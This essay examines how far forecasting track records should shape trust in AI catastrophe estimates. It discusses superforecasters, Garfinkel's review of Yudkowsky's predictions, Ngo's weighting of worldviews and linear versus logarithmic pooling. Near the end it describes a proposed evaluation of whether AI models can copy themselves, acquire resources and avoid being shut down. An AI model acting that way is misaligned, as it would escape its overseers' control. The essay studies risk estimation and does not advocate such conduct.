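In his view, superforecasters fail on all four criteria. They badly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Becoming a superforecaster is far less demanding than becoming a mathematician. The few he has talked to were sensible people who knew little about AI and relied on the rarity of extinction from new technology. They are also not intelligent enough for him to defer to them on that basis alone, just as he wouldn't defer to someone for a perfect score on a college entrance exam. He also thinks deference is bad for a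 community, because people copy one another's conclusions, produce fewer new ideas and end up with beliefs they can't explain.

A former Metaculus employee backed him up, saying that the professional forecasters he had questioned were mostly unaware of the arguments for AI risk and uninterested in them. But one XPT participant complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of machine learning.

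According to the most careful reply to Larsen, the benchmark misses do count against superforecasters, but the question is how much. AI risk depends on regulation and how quickly AI spreads as well as on technical progress, and nobody has a proven record in all three. If a few people beat the superforecasters on one hard set of questions, that doesn't justify a large shift toward those people's whole worldview. Larsen's argument is also partly circular, according to the reply, because he uses his own opinions about what good reasoning on AI looks like to dismiss people who don't share them.

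Larsen accepts that he is bootstrapping from his own views, but only on the third ground. He sees no alternative there, because you have to use your own judgment to decide whether someone's arguments are right. He doesn't object to base rates. He thinks the dispute is over which ones to use, and that a new species is a better comparison for AI than a normal technology.

That is a reasonable defence of the third ground, but it means the third ground can't persuade anyone who doesn't already agree with Larsen. The second and fourth show only that superforecasters are not special. His argument therefore depends almost entirely on the first, which sets a standard that his own side also fails. If a record has to be in the very domain in question, a good record on benchmarks is no reason to defer to anyone about catastrophe. Applied to both sides, his argument removes a reason to trust the superforecasters'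 low risk estimates but gives no reason to trust the higher estimates of people like himself.

The factual premise is also getting out of date. Larsen could fairly say that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, but in the institute's panel this spring they predicted faster progress than the experts did. Their median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2047, against the experts' 2050. They expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030. When the panel rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, superforecasters had raised their average rating by 0.39 of a level in nine months, and experts had raised theirs by 0.20. Forecasters deserve more attention if they are correcting a past mistake than if they are repeating it, though none of these questions was about catastrophe.

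### Dates that came too early

Proponents of fast progress have also made wrong predictions, which should be judged by the same standard. Hinton was wrong about radiologists. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It did not, but his wording was too vague for any scoring rule to penalise. Progress in 2025 was about two-thirds as fast as *AI 2027* predicted.

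How much a forecaster should change her risk estimate when progress is slower than she predicted depends on her reasons for it. Suppose Dora thinks highly capable AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in the next ten years and, if it arrives, a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. Her ten-year risk is then 10 percent. If slow progress leads her to lower the chance of arrival to 35 percent, her ten-year risk should fall to 7 percent. Her risk for the whole century should hardly change, because she still expects such AI eventually. But if she thinks the extra years will help researchers learn to control AI, her estimate for the century should fall somewhat, since she would surely have raised it if AI had come early.

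Slow adoption is also evidence against comparing AI to a new species. Suppose Ed gives that comparison a 60 percent probability and otherwise shares Carl's numbers, which puts his risk estimate at 9.7 percent. If he decides that what happened to the radiologists, and the long failure of AI agents at ordinary freelance work, are twice as likely if AI is a normal technology than if it is like a new species, his 60 percent falls to 43 and his risk estimate to 7 percent. Carl treated the benchmark results as equally strong evidence in the other direction, so someone who accepts both pieces of evidence would keep their original probability for the comparison.

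## The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay about how to "die with dignity", in which he treated human extinction from AI as nearly certain. Many readers in the effective altruism movement took the forecast seriously partly because it was his. Two months later Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He argued that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of anyone else who is clever and has thought about AI risk for a long time. He based this on Yudkowsky's record of predictions about earlier technologies and AI. Garfinkel still put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

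### Six examples

Garfinkel's oldest example is about nanotechnology. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected machines that build things atom by atom to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and by default to wipe out humanity. As Garfinkel understands it, this belief was a large part of the case for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first planned to build a safe superintelligence before anyone could misuse nanotechnology. Nobody has built such machines, so Yudkowsky was wrong about the date, but his claim about what people would do with them remains untested.

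In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that his small team would create superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute announced a programming language called Flare for the purpose, and Yudkowsky wrote several designs for a general intelligence. Garfinkel knows of no significant later work that builds on those designs. Gwern, who was following the project at the time, commented that he had found the premise of Flare "ludicrous" and that almost no effort went into it.

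The third example comes from a debate that Yudkowsky began in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI would improve itself explosively, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A few programmers with little computing power would find some deep insights and write an AI that could rewrite its own code and soon outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson asked whether he really expected economic output to grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thought that predicting even a much smaller jump required far better arguments than Yudkowsky's, which included that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that a small change in brain design separates people from chimpanzees.

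Since then, AI progress has required enormous amounts of computing power and data, and the leading companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year before any intelligence explosion. The part of the forecast about a basement project therefore looks wrong. But the explosion could still happen, so this forecast has not failed in the way that the date for nanotechnology did.

Two further examples concern the strength of Yudkowsky's arguments. He recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when the published case for AI risk relied heavily on a sudden takeoff that many researchers have since come to doubt. In the mid-2010s he emphasised coherence arguments, according to which an agent whose choices don't fit one consistent set of preferences will waste resources, so a capable AI will behave as if it is maximising something. The alignment researcher Rohin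 Shah and others replied that these arguments imply very little about how real AI systems will behave. Garfinkel's last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

### Old misses and open questions

One rebuttal in the comments compared citing the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essay. A MIRI employee added that Yudkowsky wrote most of the text at 17, and that his predicted date was about as overconfident as that of Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject. Yudkowsky himself has disowned nearly everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Yudkowsky's old belief also looks a lot like his current one. Garfinkel is right that the forecast belongs in the record, even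 though Yudkowsky has disowned it. But it is one forecast, made more than twenty years before the one that readers wanted to assess.

One forecast in the same early writings has held up better. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for self-improving AI to transform the world. He also expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, which did not happen. One commenter considers the AI date a good forecast because nearly everyone else at the time would have given such AI almost no chance of arriving in the 2020s. But the commenter had to make up probabilities for Yudkowsky to make this comparison, and the decade isn't over.

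The later examples have a different problem, which is that Yudkowsky and the long rebuttal's author still accept the arguments that Garfinkel considers weak. Yudkowsky can't be expected to admit errors he doesn't believe he made. It is also circular to mark him down for finding the case for doom convincing and then use the low mark as a reason to doubt that case. Critics found the same circularity, with the sides reversed, in Larsen's argument for ignoring superforecasters.

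### What Garfinkel took back

Garfinkel later posted a long list of second thoughts, in which he accepted that he had not properly defended his main claim. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, and the initial post did little to weigh those facts against his failed predictions. Garfinkel said he should have either defended the claim or presented the post simply as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are.

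He said that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage of his career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, realised that they were very plausibly a biased sample, and labelled them "cherry-picked" because he didn't want to spend the time on a full accounting. He would now narrow the point about takeoff and might drop the one about coherence. A critic noted that the only two clear misses date from the same early stage of Yudkowsky's career, so they can't establish a pattern across all of it.

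Garfinkel still believed that the record suggests a substantial bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions, although the Olympiad forecast doesn't fit this, since Yudkowsky's 16 percent was too cautious. He also maintained that being first with an idea doesn't make a person well calibrated about it. Gwern had argued that Yudkowsky deserved credit because so many researchers had moved toward his views since the 1990s, when he was almost alone in holding them. Garfinkel replied with a hypothetical person who said in 2020 that there was a 50 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. When Russia invaded Ukraine, most people raised their estimates, but to figures much closer to zero than to 50 percent. This shift toward the person's forecast didn't show that the forecast had been right.

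Those five years have passed without a nuclear war. The person who gave the warning would have a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who had gone from 1 percent to 5 would have a score of at most 0.0025. Garfinkel would still listen to pioneers somewhat more than to others, all else being equal. But he pointed out that people can be early because they are more confident than the evidence allows, and that a pioneer may become attached to the theory. People who were dismissive at first and were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

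### Correcting for overconfidence

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and that some people rely on him too heavily, but thought most effective altruists should give Yudkowsky's views more weight. In Ngo's opinion, "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for original thinking, and people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making large claims. He also suspected that Yudkowsky states the conclusions he reaches by his own reasoning, while more cautious people state estimates they have already adjusted toward everyone else's. Rewarding that adjustment would lead people to defer to others who are themselves deferring.

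Ngo described two ways to respond to an overconfident thinker. Readers can give the thinker less weight than better-calibrated people who say little that is new, or they can correct for the overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight. Ngo preferred the correction, but used a deliberately simple calculation to argue that the choice matters less than people suppose.

The question was how valuable it would be to fund an organisation that helped Yudkowsky with his work. Ngo assumed that this depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are true. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them 90 percent, while Ngo and every other researcher give them 10 percent. Someone who relied entirely on Yudkowsky would value the organisation nine times as highly as someone who relied entirely on Ngo. But the realistic options are closer together. A reader who treats Yudkowsky as one researcher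 among many ends up at about 0.1. A reader who assumes that he is overconfident by a factor of two, and then gives the corrected figure 30 percent of the weight, gets

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

or about 0.2. The two readers differ by only a factor of two, which Ngo considered small beside the other uncertainties in such a decision.

Shah objected that people also defer on how useful different projects are, and that they disagree far more about this than about whether a claim is true. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. On that figure, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic matters in only one in 10,000 possible futures, because AI kills everyone in the rest. For someone who puts doom below 50 percent, the same reasoning reduces the value of the work by less than half. Another commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer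 95 percent, which would still divide the value by 20.

Ngo's formula is also more sensitive to its inputs than his conclusion suggests. Removing the correction for overconfidence raises the answer from about 0.2 to 0.34. Keeping the correction but doubling Yudkowsky's weight to 60 percent raises it nearly as much, to 0.31.

### Weighing advice instead of probabilities

Ngo's fuller answer was that readers should work out what each worldview, or general picture of how things work, implies they should do, and then divide their money and effort among the resulting plans. He said they shouldn't combine people's probabilities one question at a time. In a longer account written after the exchange, he gave the example of applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One adviser thinks you will probably get in and regret going, and another thinks you would love it but have almost no chance.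 Both would tell you not to put much effort into the application. But if you average their views on admission and, separately, on how happy you would be, you get a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, which is more encouraging than what either of them believes.

The same thing can happen with forecasts of catastrophe. Ann and Bella, the hypothetical sceptics of the previous section, each began by putting the risk at 1 percent. Their estimates of the chance of arrival, 5 percent for Ann and 80 percent for Bella, average 42.5 percent. Their conditional risks, 20 percent and 1.25 percent, average about 10.6 percent. Multiplying the two averages gives a risk of 4.5 percent, which neither woman would accept.

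Ngo treats a person's predictions as evidence of whether they give good advice, though someone can be good at one and bad at the other. In his example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil foresees that computing power will drive AI progress, but he does so because he believes that everything is determined and individuals can't change the course of events. (Ngo made up this motive for the sake of argument.) Kurzweil would then have an excellent record but no idea which actions make a difference, so it would be a mistake to let him direct much of the budget. Conversely, someone who gives a technology a 90 percent chance when 50 percent is warranted would probably recommend working on it either way, so the overconfidence would do little harm.

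Shah accepted that dividing resources among worldviews is a reasonable way to defer, but argued that the weights still matter. If a funder lowers one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3, 20 percent of the funder's resources go elsewhere. Ngo replied that AI alignment was not short of money at the time. Shah answered that the weights also determine how newcomers are introduced to the subject. If the movement raises Yudkowsky's weight from 10 to 20 percent, it sends twice as many people to be trained in his approach, and many of them will spend years on it.

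Shah also doubted that anyone could judge past advice well enough to use it. He rated the likely effect of a person's past recommendations 7 out of 10 as a guide to future usefulness, but only 1 out of 10 for ease of assessment. He gave stated beliefs 3 for usefulness and 5 for ease. These ratings seem fair, since it's hard to say whether a forecast about computing power came true, and much harder to say how the world would have gone if more people had done as Yudkowsky recommended in 2008. Ngo's method of dividing a budget also doesn't produce a probability. Readers who only need to choose between projects may not need one, but the method can't tell them how likely catastrophe is.

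### Models that are silent about most things

A reader of Ngo's longer account raised the more basic objection that both approaches treat a worldview as an opaque whole that covers every question. The reader argued that most worldviews consist of a few strong claims about how things work and cover little else, so two worldviews seldom conflict directly. When they do, the reader said, people should examine the claims in both and find out which one fails to apply to the case at hand. Until someone has done that, they should admit that one of them must be wrong and that nobody yet knows which.

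In his debates with other researchers, Yudkowsky often declined to predict particular features of AI, and insisted only that no combination of them would make alignment easy. Ngo pointed out that Christiano and others say the opposite, so anyone who tries to combine such claims into a single picture soon reaches a contradiction. But by the end of the exchange, the two thought they might largely agree. Ngo had meant his method for people who have no time to examine the reasoning behind each view.

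Given this objection, Yudkowsky's misses should count against some of his claims more than others. He expected a sudden, local takeoff partly because he believed AI would need little computing power, so the failure of that belief is a good reason to doubt such a takeoff. It has much less bearing on whether a trained system will pursue the goals its makers intended, since an AI that needs a whole data centre can still be misaligned. Giving Yudkowsky the same weight on every topic would penalise his claims about takeoff and alignment equally. Likewise, a successful Olympiad prediction should not raise confidence in his view of alignment by much.

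### Choosing the sample first

Critics of Yudkowsky can list his poor judgments about nanotechnology and Flare, admirers can list his better predictions, and both lists can be accurate. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after his debate with Hanson began, tried to avoid such selective lists by starting from a single document, the roughly 700-page collection of the debate and related writings from 2008 to 2013. It searched the collection for every prediction on which strong evidence had since emerged, and scored both men on those predictions.

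| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of hand-entered facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Will it be easy to transfer what one AI has learned to another? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
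| Which matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

On the last question, Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even a 1996 one. The review concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better", but says that other ways of weighting the topics would give anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson. The reviewer skimmed parts of the text and may have missed some predictions.

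The table also contains less evidence than its five rows suggest. AI developers settled on one general neural network design and trained it with ever more computing power, which explains all three of Hanson's wins and why nobody needed Cyc. Informed readers also disagree about the debate. Christiano thought events had favoured Hanson on how gradual and widespread AI progress would be, but that Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive looked bad. Gwern was amazed that anyone could think Hanson vindicated, because short, simple programs given vastly more computing power now solve problems in many fields, which he considers close to what Yudkowsky expected.

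Hanson and Yudkowsky both said in 2008 that machine intelligence would be extremely important and would probably arrive this century, well before most people took the idea seriously. According to a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson now puts the chance of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky puts it above 99 percent. A reader who gives forecasters credit for believing early in AI's importance must therefore credit both men, which doesn't help in choosing between their estimates.

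Starting from one document limits cherry-picking, but the scorer still lacks any probabilities the debaters didn't state. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), published by the pseudonymous blogger Jotto999 a month before Garfinkel's post, criticizes pundits who keep warning of a recession, refuse to say when, and take the credit whenever markets fall. Jotto999 wrote that people who want a forecaster's prestige must register their predictions in advance, word them so that everyone can agree on what happened, attach numbers, and make enough of them to rule out a fluke. None of Garfinkel's six examples meets all four conditions, and neither does the table. Any verdict on Yudkowsky's record therefore depends partly on the scorer's guess at how confident he was.

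A scorer can still decide which documents to use, whose predictions to compare, and how to treat open questions before reading the forecasts. Garfinkel chose his examples after forming his opinion. He mentioned Hanson's praise of Cyc as a miss in a footnote, but he did not review anyone else's record as he did Yudkowsky's. If he had recorded every dated forecast by every participant in the same old mailing lists, he could have shown whether Yudkowsky was unusually overconfident or only unusually willing to write down his guesses.

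## How much the combined catastrophe probability should move

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute summarised its eight-week debate between AI sceptics and people concerned about AI. Most of the debate's short-range forecasts resolve in 2030. The Institute left open whether, and how much, we should trust one side's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about what AI is like by 2030. To answer this, we need to give each side a weight, choose a rule for combining their probabilities, and judge how far a record on AI progress bears on catastrophe.

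The two groups' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 percent among the concerned participants and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. These figures are used here only as an illustration, because the weights below come from benchmark forecasts by different groups, not by these 22 participants.

### An argument that hardly moved anyone

Rosenberg and colleagues called the format an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. They recruited sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the XPT, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks each participant had a call with an opponent and tried to summarise the opponent's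 view. In a survey at the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well.

Even so, the median sceptic moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had responded more to AI since the release of GPT-4. Small movements may be normal in such projects. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said that no one's had, and 41 percent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated".

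An outsider therefore can't wait for the two sides to agree on a number, and has to combine theirs.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. If the concerned group has weight w and the sceptics have weight 1 − w, then

pooled probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × 0.12%

Logarithmic pooling takes a weighted average of the log odds. An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), and its log odds are the logarithm of that number. So

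log odds of the pooled probability = w × log odds of 20% + (1 − w) × log odds of 0.12%

A probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 percent means odds of about 1 to 832. With equal weights, logarithmic pooling gives odds of 1 to √(4 × 832), or about 1 to 58, which is a probability of 1.7 percent. Linear pooling gives 10.1 percent.

A Bayes factor converts a forecasting record into a weight. For someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups, a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of the concerned group means weighting them 3 to 1, so the concerned group's weight is w = 0.75. The XPT's four AI questions support a factor of about 3 if we allow for their common cause, and 65 if we wrongly treat them as independent.

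| Weights, concerned to sceptical | Linear pooling | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 65 to 1 | 19.7% | 18.7% |

The choice of pooling rule can matter more than the forecasters' record. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 10.1 percent. Favouring the concerned group by 3 to 1 raises that by half, whereas switching to logarithmic pooling at equal weights divides it by six. Logarithmic pooling reaches 10.1 percent only when the concerned group is favoured by nearly 6 to 1. At 65 to 1 the two rules almost agree, but only because the sceptics have almost no weight.

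Linear pooling is right if one of the groups understands the risk and we don't know which. The weight w is then the probability that the concerned group is right, and the formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Even a modest chance that the risk is large therefore has a substantial effect on the pooled figure. To get that figure below 1 percent, a reader would have to be about 96 percent sure that the sceptics are right.

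Linear pooling, however, almost ignores how confident the sceptics are. If they had said one in a billion instead of 0.12 percent, the pooled figure would have fallen only from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. If a group had excellent evidence that the risk is tiny, the pooled figure would barely reflect it.

Logarithmic pooling suits cases where both groups are reading roughly the same evidence and each is likely to be wrong by some multiple. It treats an estimate that is ten times too high and one that is ten times too low as errors of about the same size. If everyone agrees that some discovery doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds also double, whereas linear pooling with fixed weights would raise them by a factor of only 1.8.

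But logarithmic pooling gives a lot of weight to the smallest forecast. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the risk at 0.0000001 percent, while a concerned participant called Riley put it at 30 percent. Pooling the two logarithmically with equal weights gives about 0.002 percent. By the end of the project, no sceptic's forecast was below 0.0001 percent. Using that figure for Claire raises the result more than thirtyfold, to 0.065 percent. Linear pooling gives 15 percent in both cases. Few people can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, so it's worrying that the result depends so heavily on the difference. One sceptic's forecast also rose during the project only because the original contained a typing error.

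Linear pooling is better suited to rewarding good records. Its weights are the probabilities that each picture of AI is right, and a Bayes factor gives those probabilities by comparing how well the two pictures predicted what happened. The weights in logarithmic pooling aren't probabilities of this kind, so a Bayes factor of 3 is no reason to average the log odds 3 to 1. But linear pooling still assumes that one of the two groups is right, and the true risk may be 3 percent, which neither group believes.

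The rules give such different combined probabilities here because the groups' forecasts are so far apart. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about other outcomes, the forecasts were closer, and the choice of rule mattered less.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Linear, equal weights | Logarithmic, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
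| AI kills over 60 percent of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes human life very poor, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 35.0% | 34.8% |

On the thousand-year question, even a record that favoured the concerned group by 3 to 1 would raise the pooled probability to only about 37 percent under either rule. Most of the argument over whom to trust is about what happens before 2100.

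For some decisions, neither the rule nor the weights matter much. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being ‘too damn high’". But a sixfold difference matters to a funder choosing between work on AI and work on pandemics.

### A discount for doubtful transfer

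The weights so far assume that a record on AI capabilities bears fully on catastrophe. Let t be the probability that it does. With probability t the reader uses the weight the record has earned, and otherwise leaves the weights equal:

w = t × (earned weight) + (1 − t) × 0.5

For a Bayes factor of 3 and t = 0.25, this gives 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5625. Linear pooling then gives 11.3 percent and logarithmic pooling gives 2.4 percent. A reader who ignores the record would get 10.1 and 1.7 percent, respectively. The value of 0.25 is invented because the evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over is too limited to estimate t.

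The formula also keeps w from rising above 0.5 + t / 2, however many benchmarks the concerned side predicts correctly. When t is 0.25, that limit is 0.625, and the pooled risk can't exceed 12.5 percent under linear pooling or 3.3 percent under logarithmic pooling. Even the inflated factor of 65 would therefore raise the pooled risk only about one percentage point above the result for a factor of 3. Evidence about t, for example from scoring forecasts of smaller AI accidents, would improve the estimate more than further benchmark predictions would.

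Other choices can easily have a larger effect than this. Rosenberg and colleagues also report each group's mean forecast, 23.8 percent for the concerned participants and 0.46 percent for the sceptics. Using means instead of medians, with equal weights, gives 12.1 percent under linear pooling and 3.7 percent under logarithmic pooling, and both increases are larger than those from the discounted record.

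### Counting progress twice

Fast progress can raise a reader's estimate of catastrophe in two ways. It makes the early arrival of powerful AI more likely, and it makes the people who predicted it look more credible. A reader who uses both has to be careful not to count the same evidence twice.

The sceptic and the worried forecaster discussed earlier put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2 and 27 percent, and the risk if advanced AI arrives by then at 5 and 30 percent. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 14.5 percent. If fast progress leads the sceptic to adopt the worried forecaster's probability of arrival, her total rises to 4.5 percent and the pooled figure to 15.8 percent. If an outsider also weights the worried forecaster 3 to 1 for having predicted the progress, the pooled figure rises to 21.4 percent.

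The same progress has now raised the combined probability twice, first through the sceptic's revision and then through the weights. After her revision, she and the worried forecaster agree about arrival and differ only on conditional risk. The last 5.6 percentage points of the increase come entirely from moving toward his 30 percent, a figure that no benchmark has tested.

Those points would be justified if t were 1, meaning that whoever was right about speed had to be right about danger too. If t is 0, the pooled figure should stay at 15.8 percent, and if t is 0.25, it should rise to 17.2 percent.

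Published estimates can lead to a similar mistake. A forecaster who gives a probability in 2026 has already seen AI win Olympiad gold. An outsider who raises that probability because AI has improved so much since 2022 is counting the same progress twice.

### Many voices, one source

Suppose an outsider pools two estimates, 20 percent and 0.12 percent, then hears of ten more people who say 20 percent. If the outsider weights all twelve equally, the pooled estimate rises from 10.1 to 18.3 percent under linear pooling and from 1.7 to 13.8 percent under logarithmic pooling. But if the ten newcomers took their figure from an essay by the person who first gave the 20 percent estimate, they have added no information about catastrophe, and the pooled estimate should not change.

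When forecasters have independent evidence, on the other hand, the combined probability can deserve to be higher than their average. Suppose two people both start at 1 percent, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 20 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds by about 25, so someone who knew both would be at 86 percent. If they had found the same piece of evidence, the combined probability should be 20 percent. Both pooling rules return 20 percent in either case because they use only the forecasts, not the evidence behind them.

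The participants in the debate were far from independent. Rosenberg and colleagues found their concerned participants largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the effective altruism movement. Nine of the eleven sceptics belonged to the small community of superforecasters. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of 0.5, eleven of them carry as much information as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent people, so it is sensible to treat each group as a single forecaster, as the calculations above do. For the same reason, a petition with thousands of signatures on either side should move a reader much less than thousands of independent opinions would.

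### Deferring to people who defer

The problem gets worse when people adjust their estimates toward one another's before anyone asks for them. Suppose one researcher has studied the arguments for years and puts the risk at 20 percent. Her nine colleagues would each say 2 percent on their own, but out of respect for her they move halfway to her figure and report 11 percent. An outsider who averages all ten estimates gets 11.9 percent, and may be impressed that every expert puts the risk above 10 percent. Without the adjustment, the average would have been 3.8 percent. The outsider has unknowingly given the first researcher 55 percent of the weight instead of 10 percent.

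The nine acted reasonably, since moving toward a better-informed colleague is often wise, but it is a mistake to treat the ten answers as separate judgements. The remedy is to ask each person what they thought before they considered anyone else's opinion, although after years of discussion many may no longer know.

The debate illustrates how much people rely on their own side. For each group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people who agreed with it would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to a 6 percent probability of existential catastrophe if at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, said that their own probability had halved. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the same question would not move. The sceptics would go from 0.1 to 1 percent if the XPT's median superforecaster put extinction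 from AI at 5 percent or more.

Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when they learn something important. That is a good reason if the peers respond to events. If they mostly watch each other, a group can keep its views because nobody has changed theirs yet, or change them together because one person did.

### Readers who have examined the arguments

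A forecaster's record is a substitute for checking her reasoning, so the better a reader can check it, the less the record should matter. Suppose her record raises the probability that her argument for danger is sound from 50 to 75 percent. A reader who judges such arguments correctly 90 percent of the time then studies hers and concludes that it is flawed. He should put the probability that it is sound at 25 percent, compared with 10 percent if he didn't know her record. If he judges correctly 99 percent of the time, he should put it at about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent without the record. The record therefore makes a difference of 25 percentage points to someone who hasn't read the argument, 15 to the reader who is right 90 percent of the time, and about 2 to the one who is right 99 percent of the time.

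Hardly anyone can claim to be right 99 times out of 100 about AI risk. The two groups understood each other's arguments, yet their final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160, so at least one group of careful people had judged those arguments badly. Many participants on both sides stressed that they were not claiming to predict distant events with confidence, and a reader who has studied the same arguments should be just as wary of feeling certain. Forecasters' records therefore have some value, even for experts.

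A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary went further, arguing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade clever people with a good forecasting record, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. Another commenter had pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer an argument with several steps, while a sceptic can say that nothing like it has ever happened. The first commenter accepted this but replied that it doesn't make such arguments more reliable.

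His point has some force, but how Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants weakens it. They picked sceptics who already gave very low estimates, and persuading people chosen for disagreeing with a conclusion is a harsh test of the argument for it. The sceptics' arguments also failed to bring the concerned group's estimates anywhere near 1 percent.

### What the participants said would move them

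During the debate, the organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds. For the most promising, participants gave the probability that the event would happen, usually by 2030, and the risk of catastrophe if it did. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar independent evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to remove only about 5 percent of the disagreement.

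Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the small effect with a sceptic called Blake, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20 percent, and a concerned participant called Yael, who put it at 22.9 percent. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's to only 0.22 percent, which would widen the gap between them. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4 percent and Blake's would barely change. Both considered the second outcome more likely. The small convergence they could expect would therefore come mostly from Yael becoming less worried as years passed without such a finding.

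Questions about ordinary capabilities did even less to bring the groups together. On a question about AI coding, the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 percent whether or not AI reached the milestone, while the median concerned participant's was 25 percent if it did and 16 percent if it didn't. On a question about AI solving new mathematical problems, the sceptics' median estimates were 0.12 and 0.10 percent, and the concerned group's was slightly lower if AI succeeded (20 percent) than if it failed (23.75 percent). Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answers to both questions to widen the gap a little.

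The participants disagreed about whether it would be good or bad news if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten of the 22 said this would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

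Sceptics also expect to move so little for a mathematical reason. A consistent person's estimate today equals the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. If she puts the risk at 0.1 percent today, she can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to her estimate being 1 percent or higher in 2030. She may still move a long way, but only if something happens that she considered unlikely.

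If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, another impressive result in coding or mathematics should barely move the sceptics and should move the concerned group by several percentage points at most. A sceptic who said in 2023 that progress in coding would leave her at 0.12 percent isn't being stubborn if she is still there. Such results could change an outsider's pooled estimate a great deal only by changing the weights, so the size of the change would depend on t.

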